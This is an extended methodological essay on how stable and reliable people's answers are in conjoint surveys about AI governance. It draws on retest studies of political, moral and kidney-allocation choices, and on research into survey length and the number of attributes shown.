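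Response errors are a less likely explanation for some of the group differences in the AI survey than for others. Elite respondents had a smaller safety gap than the rest but a larger preference for government over companies. A higher error rate in one group would have shrunk both of its gaps, so error rates can't explain both findings. Carelessness also wouldn't produce the difference between people who see AI as risky and people who see it as an opportunity, because the first group had a much larger safety gap while the two groups differed less on the other two preferences.

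The same arithmetic can test whether response errors explain the differences between countries. For India's observed safety gap of 3.0 points to reflect a true gap of 12.5, errors would have to shrink the gap by about three-quarters. That requires an IRR of about 53%, barely above the 50% that random answers would give and 20 points below the lowest that Clayton and colleagues measured. But the Indian estimate is imprecise, and at the top of its range, about 6 points, an IRR of 62% would be enough. India's sample was also young, with 47% of respondents under 35 compared with 24% in Germany. Errors may well explain part of the difference between India and Europe, but probably not all of it. The formula rules out carelessness as the explanation for China, because errors large enough to turn 12.5 points into 1.3 would imply a true Chinese preference for government rules of over 100 points, which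 is impossible.

### A British trial with a planned repeat

At least one conjoint survey about AI includes a repeated task. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a plan to ask 2,211 British adults to choose between computer programs that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. The programs differ in how many at-risk children they catch, how many families they spare a needless investigation, how easily a social worker can overrule them, and how open they are about how they work. Each respondent would make six choices, and a seventh task would repeat the first with the programs' positions swapped.

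The protocol includes plans to publish the share of people who answer consistently and to test whether consistency depends on which programs people see. That test would check one of the correction's main assumptions in a survey about AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons had already allowed for slips when planning the sample, which raised the smallest effect the trial could detect from 3 points to 3.9. This allowance corresponds to an IRR of about 80%.

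The trial was due to run in July and August 2025, but its consistency rate doesn't seem to be public yet. The American Economic Association's registry entry for the trial, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025), was last revised in July 2025. It lists the study as "in development" and contains no results. If the rate is published, it may overstate how consistently people would answer a survey about governance, because a program that misses fewer endangered children is easier to picture than an international regulation that promotes innovation.

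### No opinion, or a badly recorded one?

The dispute over why people change their answers is much older than conjoint surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many of them have no opinion to report and answer more or less at random, even on the major issues of a presidential campaign. He called these answers "nonattitudes". If the same is true of AI governance, some of the answers a survey collects are close to random.

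A single repeat can't tell Converse's account from Clayton and colleagues' swapping error. Take an IRR of 75%. Perhaps everyone has a preference and misreports it 15% of the time. Or perhaps half of the respondents flip coins, and so agree with themselves half the time, while the other half never slip. Both produce 75%. (Asking a third time wouldn't help, since both predict that 62.5% of people would answer the same way all three times. The predictions differ only from the fourth asking, and then by 3 points.)

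The two accounts imply different sizes for the safety gap. If half the public answers at random, an observed gap of 12 points is the average of 24 points among people with opinions and zero among everyone else. If the people answering at random have no preference, 12 is the right figure for the public as a whole, and correcting it to 17 would attribute preferences to people who don't have them. If they have preferences similar to everyone else's but were too distracted to express them, the right figure is 24 and the correction is too small. The formula's figure of 17 assumes that everyone has a preference and about the same chance of misreporting it. The second assumption can't be quite right, because Clayton and colleagues found that some kinds of people are consistently less reliable than others.

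Jenke and King argue against Converse by citing decades of research that repeatedly finds the same patterns in people's attitudes, which random answers wouldn't produce. They add that attempts to persuade people usually fail, which would be odd if people had no views to defend. These are good arguments about familiar issues. Jenke and King accept that everyone lacks preferences on some subjects and defend the public's opinions only on "major issues".

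Christopher Achen gave the best-known reply to Converse in 1975, arguing that people's opinions are real and fairly stable but survey questions measure them with a lot of noise. Jenke and King tested this idea by rewriting four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study that broke the rules of good question design. One asked about two things at once, and others lacked labels on their answer scales. They randomly gave people either the old wording or the new one. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and chance could explain all four changes. Jenke and King could make answers less stable only with wording as tangled as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

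Better wording might not help, because a loaded word pushes the first and second answers in the same direction. Removing it changes the average without making the two answers agree more often. The question still matters, though. Jenke and King also found almost no instability when they asked people their gender, but 53% when they asked them to place themselves on a long seven-point question about environmental regulation, although seven options leave more room for change than two. They regard difficult questions as a trigger for human randomness, not a fault in the instrument. Achen's defenders could reasonably call that a relabelling. The distinction hardly matters for someone designing an AI survey, since easier questions should help either way.

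A third account, proposed by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman in 1992, is that most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever is foremost in their mind at the time. When asked about AI rules, someone might think of a cousin who lost a job and choose safety, then remember a medical breakthrough and choose innovation. On this account, neither answer is a mistake or the person's "true" preference.

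To test this, Jenke and King asked people the same question immediately before both the first task and its repeat, so that they would have the same thought in mind each time. They tried five such questions, and instability barely changed. That is evidence against shifting thoughts as the main cause of changes within a few minutes. It's weaker evidence against the theory as a whole, because people's thoughts have little time to shift during one survey, which is partly why Clayton and colleagues chose a short gap. But shifting thoughts should produce more changes over longer gaps, and agreement in Clayton and colleagues' one-week comparison was no lower than within minutes.

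### Randomness in people who know what they want

Jenke and King argue that people change their answers because they are partly random, even when they have a clear preference and understand the question. People's attention drifts, they remember different things, and their brains are noisy. Jenke and King call this "intrinsic human stochasticity" and compare it with the variation biologists expect between two measurements of the same living thing, however good the instrument.

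Their most striking evidence comes from eight experiments in which they told people the odds. In the first, respondents learned only that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A would be better for them and the country, and a one in four chance that Candidate B would be. They then chose between A and B for four different offices. Anyone who wanted the best chance of getting the better candidate should have picked A every time, but 45% of people didn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with B as the favourite, with different odds, and with questions beforehand to check that people understood. Across the eight versions, between 45% and 66% of people departed from the best strategy, with an average of 50.5%.

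Many such people seem to follow a habit called *probability matching*, which psychologists have also observed in pigeons, fish and bees. Instead of always choosing the likelier option, they choose it about as often as it is likely to be right. This costs them something. If A is better with a probability of 70%, always choosing A is right 70% of the time, while matching is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. It also makes people contradict themselves. Someone who chooses A with probability $\pi$ will give two different answers to the same question with probability

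$$2\pi(1-\pi)$$

which is 18% when $\pi$ is 0.9 and 37.5% when it is 0.75. An average instability of 23% would need no misreading at all if people matched and were typically about 87% sure.

The experiments don't establish how much of the 23% arises this way. Choosing A for three offices and B for the fourth could be a deliberate hedge, like spreading savings across several funds. In one version, respondents divided ten votes between two candidates in a single election, and Jenke and King counted those who split their votes as choosing stochastically. But someone who would split them seven to three every time is consistent. The experiments do show that many people won't simply pick the better bet, even when told which one it is.

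In a setting closer to an ordinary survey, Jenke and King used webcams to track where 609 people looked during a conjoint task and its repeat. People whose eyes took very different routes the second time were more likely to change their answer. Because webcam tracking is imprecise, the researchers also ran the tracker twice on the same recording of one respondent. The difference between those two tracks, which had to come from the equipment, could explain at most 40% of the average difference between respondents' first and second routes. They also asked some respondents how preoccupied they had been just before the survey with worries about work, health, money or family. Among those who answered "very", 34% changed their choice, compared with 21% of those who weren't preoccupied at all. People who spent only a couple of seconds on a task were no more consistent than chance.

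These results suggest that a good deal of instability does not depend on the survey's subject. Someone worrying about rent will make mistakes whether the questions are about housing, candidates or AI. That makes it more reasonable to borrow an IRR from studies of other subjects, at least to set a lower limit on how often people make mistakes.

### Are preferences about AI simply weak?

Weak preferences may also cause people to change their answers, and in surveys on AI governance they probably do. In the experiments with known odds, participants were told how likely each candidate was to be better, so uncertainty couldn't explain a change. Respondents in an AI survey instead have to work out for themselves whether company-written rules would be stricter or looser, and most have probably never thought about it. Jenke and King's surveys mainly concerned policies and candidates, which are more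 familiar.

Their own formula for probability matching also implies that instability is highest when $\pi$ is near one half, meaning that people hardly lean in either direction. At 0.6 it is still 48%. So intrinsic randomness and weak preferences aren't really competing explanations, because randomness has more effect on people who don't much mind which option wins. Jenke and King report that people change their answers more often when the two options are similar, though not by enough to explain most of the instability. Clayton and colleagues looked for the same effect and found no systematic evidence of it. In the AI survey, 12 of the 28 possible pairs differed in just one feature, so many people were choosing between fairly similar proposals.

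Whether to apply the correction depends partly on why people change their answers. Suppose that everyone leans mildly, choosing their favoured aim 70% of the time, and that 60% of people favour safety. Safety proposals will then win 54% of the contests ($0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3$), and the correction will turn that back into 60%. A minister might want both figures, because the corrected one shows how many people lean towards safety, while the raw one also reflects how mildly they lean.

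The correction would be wrong under a model that economists often use. It assumes that how much a person values each option varies from moment to moment, and that people always choose what they value most at the time. A changed answer is then a real, if brief, change of preference, so there is no error to remove. Clayton and colleagues concede in their supplement that the correction "should be avoided" if people behave like this and never make mistakes. They reject the model for most surveys because people often break its rules when little is at stake. The British trial will base its main analysis on models of this kind and also report estimates with the correction.

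The limited evidence on AI suggests that the weakness of people's preferences varies with the question. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, well-informed people leaned further than the rest only towards government, not towards safety. If people who know little about AI were mostly answering at random, they would have leaned towards safety much less than the well-informed did. So the uninformed majority seems to have some view about safety, or at least a consistent reaction to the word, and a weaker one about who should write the rules. The near-even splits on the second and third attributes are consistent with this, although strong views on opposite sides would also produce an even split.

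Lundgren and Tallberg's data could separate those two possibilities, because respondents rated both proposals in every pair from 1 to 7 as well as choosing between them. If the survey contains the accidental repeats, the researchers can check whether people changed their choice mainly when they had given both proposals the same rating. If so, and if people rarely switched when the ratings were far apart, weak preferences would explain much of the instability. If people switched just as often between proposals they had rated 2 and 6, slips or intrinsic randomness would be the better explanation.

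## Do value judgements about AI hold over days and weeks?

Nobody seems to have given the same people an AI governance conjoint twice, days or weeks apart. Lundgren and Tallberg questioned each respondent once, so their data can't show whether someone who picked the safety proposal in December would have picked it again in January. The closest evidence comes from a survey about AI in healthcare, general scales of attitudes to AI, and studies that had people repeat moral choices over a week or two.

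Vo, Woode and Chen surveyed members of the Australian public about 20 features of AI in healthcare and repeated the survey six months later. They presented the results, *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, in May 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a health economics research society. In both waves, people cared most that AI should cause no harm, be accurate and keep data private. Industry self-regulation, promoting innovation, knowing who funded a system and involving patients in its development ranked near the bottom both times. This order is consistent with the preference for safety over innovation in the governance conjoint, although the Australian survey was about healthcare.

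The analysis covers only the 316 respondents who said that their attitude to AI hadn't changed between the surveys. This is a sensible way to test a questionnaire, because a score that changes with someone's opinion isn't a measurement error. But it leaves out the people who would show how often opinions about AI change in six months, so the measured reliability could be good even if public opinion changed a lot.

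Vo and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the people (or items) scored:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance due to a general shift between the two occasions, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. With lasting variance of 8, remaining variance of 2 and no shift, the ICC is 0.80. If every score goes up by 2 points in the second survey, $\sigma_t^2$ becomes 2 and the ICC drops to 0.67. An ordinary correlation would stay at 0.80, because adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

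*Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* uses Koo and Li's labels, under which an ICC between 0.75 and 0.90 is "good". In their abstract, Vo and colleagues also call the result good, but they don't give a number there or make clear whether the coefficient compares people or features. It seems more likely to compare the average importance of the 20 features in each wave. If so, it shows that the sample's priorities were stable, though individuals could still have changed their answers in opposite directions.

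### Attitude scales and repeated surveys

General attitudes to AI look very stable. In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, 378 Chinese postgraduates completed a scale of attitudes to generative AI twice, and their total scores correlated at 0.856. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) also reports good reliability for a 12-item scale that 150 German students answered twice, four to five weeks apart.

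Part of this stability comes from adding up many answers. If single items correlate at $\rho$ between occasions and their errors are independent, the total of $k$ comparable items correlates at

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 12 items, a correlation of only 0.33 per item gives 0.86 for the total. A conjoint choice is a single item. When its two options are equally popular, an agreement rate of $a$ equals a correlation of $2a-1$, so 79.5% agreement corresponds to 0.59. A scale can therefore look much more stable than a conjoint choice even if each of its questions is less stable. A scale also measures something less specific, since a person can be consistently positive about AI and still change their mind about who should write the rules.

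National surveys better show how fast overall opinion moves. Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. At least 13% of people must have changed their answer over those four years (ignoring people who entered or left the adult population). That is a large shift for a policymaker, but it averages only about 0.06 percentage points a week, so it can't explain why a fifth of respondents change a conjoint answer within days. Opinion can also reverse direction. Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues report in *Monitor Digital Working Society* that German interest in AI rose during 2025 and then fell slightly in January 2026.

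A trend of this kind shows only the net movement. To see how many people moved each way, researchers have to interview the same people again, as a Dutch project set out to do. The University of Amsterdam's *70% of Dutch people don't use generative AI* (2024) announced interviews with the same respondents every six months. *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (de León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for six waves, with 3,921 people in the first. AlgoSoc had completed five waves by May 2026.

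One AlgoSoc question asks people to name the five values that matter most for automated decision systems. Because they have to prioritize, the question is closer to a trade-off than an agree-or-disagree item is. AlgoSoc plots the answers as trends by age, gender, education and political leaning. The same data could show how many individuals kept their top value from one wave to the next. That would be the nearest thing to a retest of AI governance priorities in a general population, and it wouldn't need any new interviews.

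### Who should get the kidney?

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from the kind of moral choices that researchers use to train AI tools. For example, researchers ask people which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney and fit a model to their answers, which could then help with real allocations. Developers usually ask only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people repeatedly over two weeks.

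In the second and larger of their two studies, participants could complete up to ten sessions, each with 60 pairs of invented patients. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, how much they could work afterwards, and their weight. Six pairs came back twice in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' sides and reordered the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave at least half of the 600 answers and stayed in the analysis.

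Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were contested. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had a dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants picked the first patient 52.9% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a pair's presentations in which a person chose the patient they picked more often. Stability averaged above 99% for the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% for the contested ones. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four chose each patient close to half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

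Carelessness doesn't explain this well. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, but they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. This check would catch a wrong click but not a misread row, because the window named only "Patient A" or "Patient B". People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

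How close a choice was for a person explains more of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then used those weights to score both patients in each pair. On the contested pairs, people chose more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (correlation 0.43). Erratic people's estimated weights tend to come out small, which would make all their choices look close and artificially produce the same correlation. The researchers avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

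This result makes trade-offs harder to measure with such surveys, because people waver most on close cases, which reveal the most about how they weigh one good against another. Answers to easy cases are stable but reveal little about this weighing. A conjoint survey on AI governance deliberately includes many close cases.

### Eighty per cent, by two routes

The 86% to 88% can't be set directly beside the 79.5% that Clayton and colleagues found for conjoint tasks a week apart. By the same arithmetic as for swapping errors, someone who chooses their usual patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions only 76% of the time. But people differ in how steady they are, and the average over all of them is

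$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2m + 2(m^2 + v^2)$$

where $m$ is the mean stability and $v$ its standard deviation. The spread raises the result, because agreement climbs faster than stability does near the top of the range. For the three contested pairs, $m$ is 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%, and $v$ is a little over 14 points each time. The formula gives 79.6%, 80.6% and 82.9%. These figures are slightly too high, since the formula allows an answer to be matched with itself. With 10 to 20 presentations per person, removing those matches takes off a point or two and leaves roughly 80%.

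Two quite different surveys, one about kidney patients and one about political candidates, produced nearly the same number. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the kidney figure depends on which pairs the researchers chose to repeat. With easier pairs, it would have been close to 100%.

A larger follow-up shows how much the choice of pairs matters. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, which implies very roughly 90% to 70% agreement between sessions. Answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features split evenly.

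The ordinary questions in Clayton and colleagues' one-week survey offered the same positions as the conjoint, such as the view that the free market can handle economic problems without government. Although both formats drew on the same opinions, people repeated their ordinary answers more often than their conjoint choices. On party preference, 97.4% repeated their answer, as did 86.7% and 90.7% on two policy questions. People were fairly sure of each opinion separately but less sure how to combine them, and trade-off tasks exist to measure how people combine opinions.

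Their result also limits how much real change can have happened in the week. Suppose a share $d$ of people truly switched preference between the two surveys, and that everything else is momentary error. Then

$$\text{agreement after a week} = \text{IRR} - d\,(2\,\text{IRR} - 1)$$

where IRR is the agreement within minutes. The 77% average from the eight replicated studies is already below 79.5%, which leaves no room for real change. Even the steadiest of the eight, at 80.7%, would imply that only about 2% of people had changed their minds. The studies had different subjects and samples, so a gap of a few points between them means little. Still, most of what looks like changing one's mind over a week seems to be there within minutes.

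### Dilemmas a week apart

Moral philosophers use a similar trade-off task, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six such dilemmas to people from the US and the UK, most of them British, and repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and 288 people completed both waves and were attentive enough to be included.

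Participants' two ratings of each dilemma correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of all ratings changed, typically by nearly two points. In 14% of cases (8% to 20% depending on the dilemma), people crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and in another 11% they moved onto or off the midpoint. The remaining 75% or so stayed on the same side or at the midpoint. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the changes didn't come from a small group of erratic people.

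| What people judged | Time between answers | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Political candidates (conjoint) | about a week | 79.5% |
| Party and policy (ordinary questions) | about a week | 86.7% to 97.4% |
| Kidney patients, contested pairs | up to two weeks | about 80% |
| Kidney patients, easy pairs | up to two weeks | 98% to 99% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 6 to 8 days | about 75% |

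If someone repeated the AI governance conjoint after a week, a reasonable guess is that 70% to 80% of answers would match. The lower half of that range is perhaps more likely, because people know less about international AI rules than about political parties.

The kidney study suggests another reason, besides slips cancelling out, why averages can be steady when individuals aren't. People resembled their earlier selves only a little more than they resembled each other. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since even models fitted to a made-up participant who followed a fixed rule without exception agreed only 88.6%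 of the time.

Random slips shrink a majority without reversing it, so Boerstler and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they worry that instability also undermines majorities. They point to the pair in which the first patient won 52.9% of choices, but the better reason to distrust that figure is that it comes from only 52 people. Instability is a much bigger problem for a tool meant to copy one person's judgements. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on the least stable group of participants made wrong predictions up to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the most stable group.

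### Noise or a change of mind?

With only two interviews, researchers can't tell a slip from a new opinion, because both appear as one changed answer. A third interview helps. For example, 1,000 people might choose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal in three successive weeks, and 200 of them might change their answer between the first week and the second.

| | If answers are only noisy | If opinions really change |
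|---|---|---|
| Changed between weeks 1 and 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, back to the first answer in week 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Week 3 answer differs from week 1 | 200 | 400 |

The second column assumes that each person has the same chance of choosing safety each time. "Safety, innovation, safety" is then as likely as "innovation, safety, safety", and half of the people who switch will switch back. The third column assumes that new opinions last and that another 200 people change theirs in the second week. A longer gap between answers therefore keeps lowering agreement if opinions really change, but makes no difference if the switching is noise.

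Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third wave to test whether changes in judgement lasted. They argued that if people had changed their judgement for a reason, the change should last. The odds of a reversal between the second and third waves were 4.9 times as high for judgements that had already reversed once, and they concluded that the earlier changes did not generally persist.

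The odds ratio doesn't quite support that. With reversal rates of 14% and 12% in the two intervals, it implies that roughly a third of the judgements that reversed in the first interval flipped back in the second, while fewer than one in ten of the others changed. If the switching were pure noise, half would have flipped back. The true share could be higher than a third, because the statistical model adjusts for people and dilemmas that are changeable throughout. A simple count of the judgements that flipped back would be more informative. On these numbers, much of the switching was noise, and some of it may have been lasting.

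Their other evidence for noise is stronger. Participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Scores for open-mindedness didn't predict who reversed, and two tests of reflective thinking had weak effects in opposite directions. In the Australian healthcare survey, Vo and colleagues kept only people who reported no change of attitude. If most reversals happen without a reported change of mind, that filter will have let much of the noise through. If the ICC did compare individuals, the remaining noise would make a good result more impressive.

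Keswani and colleagues found a small sign of real drift. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less similar the models of a person's choices were, although the correlation was only −0.12. Some people relied more and more on the one or two features they cared about most. Others kept using many features and answered inconsistently throughout, and a large group changed its priorities considerably from session to session.

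Even the clearest of these patterns is hard to interpret. Someone who starts with eight features and ends with two may have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have got tired of reading, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. That seems right, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that people often won't have a reason to give.

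### When the technology changes between interviews

Unlike kidneys and runaway trolleys, AI changes from one week to the next. Someone who chose innovation last year and chooses safety now may have the same values as before. They might always have wanted as much innovation as is compatible with low risk, and now think the risk is higher. The survey would record a changed preference when only their belief about the risk had changed. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky choose safety more often, so this is likely to happen whenever news changes how risky AI seems.

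A retest can partly separate real changes in preference from random switching by asking about beliefs as well as choices in every wave. If people who come to see AI as riskier move towards safety, while people whose view of the risk is unchanged only switch back and forth, then the first group's changes are not just random. This wouldn't prove that the change in belief caused the change in choice, since a more negative view of technology companies could have caused both. Giving new information to a random subset of respondents would be a better test of cause, but it answers the slightly different question of what people would choose if they knew more.

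Researchers could also vary the gap between surveys by asking a random half of the respondents again after a week and the other half after six months. Noise should be about the same in both groups, so any extra disagreement after six months would come from real change. Each wave should also include the same task twice, to measure noise directly. Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. showed every repeated pair twice in each session, but their stability figures pool those repeats with the ones from other days.

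*Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) discusses the possibility that repeated questions change panel members' attitudes by making them reflect on the subject. The risk seems greater for AI governance than for party politics, because many respondents will be considering the trade-off for the first time. Researchers can check for this effect by including a fresh sample in each wave. If new respondents and returning members give the same average answers, the interviews probably haven't shifted opinion much.

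Measuring these changes requires a large sample. If 1,000 people answered the same task twice in the first session and again a week later, the margin of error on the share who truly changed their minds would be about 6 or 7 percentage points, wide enough to hide the sort of change one would expect in a week. Four thousand people would halve the margin, but researchers would have to recruit many more than that because people drop out. Of the 1,410 people who began Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks.

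## Does the number or difficulty of the tasks change the answers?

A survey can be "short" because it has few choices, few features to compare in each choice, little time per choice, or few questions overall. It can be short in one of these ways but not in others. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three features, but each person made nine choices, rated all eighteen proposals and worked through a questionnaire with 48 numbered questions.

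### Thirty choices in a row

One team of political scientists has produced much of the evidence on the number of tasks and attributes. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of attributes. In a companion experiment in 2015, the same team had each person make 30 choices, far more than usual. They recruited 4,921 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,613 through Survey Sampling International (SSI), a panel company that later became part of Dynata. Each task showed two invented candidates for US president. Everyone saw the candidates' party and education, plus between 2 and 18 other attributes.

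The worry was that respondents would *satisfice*, or give an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out their own view. If they did this more as they tired, the effects of party and education should have shrunk towards zero. The table shows those effects in percentage points for the Mechanical Turk respondents.

| | First task | Second task | Thirtieth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
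| Education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |

Most of the decline came between the first task and the second. Over the next 28 tasks, the decline was half a point for party and a little over one point for education, and chance could explain both. If extra slips caused all of the later decline for party, they would have lowered an IRR of 77% only to about 76%. The SSI respondents showed the same pattern. Growing fatigue would have produced a gradual decline, so the early drop more likely happened because people look harder at the first screen when it is new.

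However, a steady effect doesn't prove that respondents kept reading carefully, because someone who starts reading only the party row will produce a party effect at least as large as before. The researchers also checked several other attributes, including age, military service and policy positions, and those effects stayed steady too, which makes it less likely that respondents were reading only the party row.

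The researchers also warned that people might tire sooner when judging complex policy proposals than when judging candidates, job applicants or consumer products, which are more familiar. AI regulation is a complex policy subject of this kind. Mechanical Turk workers are also unusually practised at surveys, though the SSI result suggests that this is less of a problem than it might seem.

### More rows to read

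When a task shows only a few attributes, people guess at what is missing. A voter who sees only a candidate's party will infer the candidate's views on same-sex marriage, so the effect of party will include the effect of those views. Bansak and colleagues call this *masking*. In the AI survey, "government authorities" may suggest inspections and fines, while "technology firms" may suggest expertise or leniency. The estimate for government is still correct, but it includes whatever people read into the word. Adding attributes for enforcement and cost would separate these effects, but people would have more to read and might satisfice more.

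It is hard to measure the price, because a new row changes both what people know and how much work they have to do. Bansak and colleagues got round this by looking for filler rows that people didn't connect with the main ones. They showed 2,489 people a candidate's party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, and had them guess other facts about the candidate. If no main attribute shifted the guesses about a fact by more than 7 points, that fact could serve as filler. The researchers then gave new respondents between 0 and 35 fillers, such as the name of a famous relative. (They chose the later fillers by judgement, without testing them first.)

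Without fillers, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 20 points in both the Mechanical Turk and SSI samples. The effect was lowest with many fillers, but was still about 15 points in both samples.

Facts about famous relatives are easy to ignore, so the team ran a second study on hotel rooms, with fillers that guests might care about, such as the material of the pillows. The effects shrank much more than in the first study. With 18 fillers, the advantage of an ocean view over a mountain view dropped from 17.5 points to 8.2, and the penalty for paid high-speed internet, compared with free standard internet, dropped from 30.3 points to 13.1. With six fillers, each effect kept at least two-thirds of its original size. The effects all shrank at a similar rate, so the ranking of what mattered to guests stayed the same.

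Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to satisficing. Some decline would probably occur even if everybody read every word, because a room's view will decide fewer choices when the rooms also differ in eighteen other ways. But those other differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effects on ratings of individual rooms fell in much the same way, and a rating depends less on the other room.

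Whatever the cause, real AI laws have far more than three features, so the 12.5-point safety gap probably overstates how often the aim alone would decide between two real bills. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, make this argument about conjoint experiments in general. In their model, a person's overall evaluation of a proposal $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, u_k(x_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1$$

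where $u_k(x_k)$ is how much the person likes the proposal's level on attribute $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight that attribute gets. Because the weights add up to one, each attribute gets a third of the total if someone weighs three equally, but only a tenth if they weigh ten. A survey that shows three rows draws attention to those three and makes each seem more important than it would be in life. Fu and Li tested the prediction on existing conjoint studies and on new experiments of their own, and found that effects shrink, or even reverse, as attributes are added.

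This doesn't conflict with the correction for slips, which raises the safety gap from 12 points to about 17. The correction estimates what people would choose between three-row proposals if they never slipped, while Fu and Li question whether such choices resemble choices between laws.

The two teams agree that effects get smaller as attributes are added, but disagree about whether the attributes keep their order of importance. Bansak and colleagues found that they did, though with filler attributes that people didn't associate with the main ones. Fu and Li argue that one attribute can change how much weight people give another, which could reverse the order. People surely do connect an AI law's aim with its cost and enforcement, so the hotel result covers an easier case. But Ehret's older survey on banning algorithms used seven attributes and still found effects as large as 22 points, so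 concern about harm can remain when a survey includes other attributes.

Eye-tracking helps explain how people cope with more rows. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, Jenke, Bansak and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of students and local residents in a Duke University laboratory as they chose between presidential candidates. Each person made 120 choices, in six sets of 20. The tables had five, eight or eleven attributes and two or three candidates, so they ranged from 10 to 33 cells.

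As the tables grew, people looked at more cells but a smaller share of them. Their choices stayed fairly similar because they skipped rows they didn't care about and took in new information when it mattered to them. The attributes people looked at most also tended to have the largest effects on their choices, which suggests that an AMCE reflects what people pay attention to. Fu and Li cite the same study to support their own position, because attention per row fell and a few effects changed direction.

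Skipping rows works well for people who already know which ones matter. Most American voters know what they think of the two parties, but someone seeing the choice between national and international AI rules for the first time can't know whether to skip it. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three attributes to keep the comparison manageable. The candidate and hotel results suggest that they could have added three or four more without much loss of response quality, though nobody has shown this for a subject as unfamiliar as AI governance.

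### Seconds per choice

A survey can also be short because respondents rush through it. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent about two seconds on a conjoint task changed their answer roughly half the time. The rate fell steeply among people who took longer, to about 22% at ten seconds, but was no lower among people who took a minute or two.

People who rush may differ from others in ways that also make them inconsistent. To isolate the effect of time, Jenke and King randomly gave respondents two, four, six, eight or unlimited seconds for each task. Instability was again about 50% at two seconds and fell to 26% at six. These limits are upper bounds on thinking time, since respondents may not have spent all of it thinking about the task.

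The formula for swapping errors predicts that a true safety gap of 17 points would disappear if everyone answered in two seconds. The gap would appear as about 12 points if everyone took six seconds, and just under 13 if they took ten. A few seconds of reading therefore make a large difference, but more time after that adds very little.

Across different questions, the ones that take longest to answer get the least stable answers, which looks like the opposite of the earlier result. Jenke and King randomly assigned people to one of eleven questions, ranging from their gender to their position on environmental regulation, and asked each question twice. The standard conjoint task fell near the middle, at about 15 seconds and 26% instability. The two findings are compatible because hard questions need more time than easy ones, and answers to any question are less reliable when people spend too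 little time on it.

The highest figure was 53%, for the environmental question. That question had seven possible answers, so people choosing at random would have changed theirs 86% of the time (six times out of seven).

Jenke and King conclude that researchers should write questions in the language people use, and suggest measuring a question's difficulty by timing people's answers in a small trial run. The AI survey could probably be improved this way. For example, one row began "The actors developing the proposed regulation would be", which could have been "Who writes the rules". But the eleven questions in the comparison differed in subject as well as wording, so it didn't isolate the effect of wording. When Jenke and King reworded four questions and kept the subject the same, stability hardly changed.

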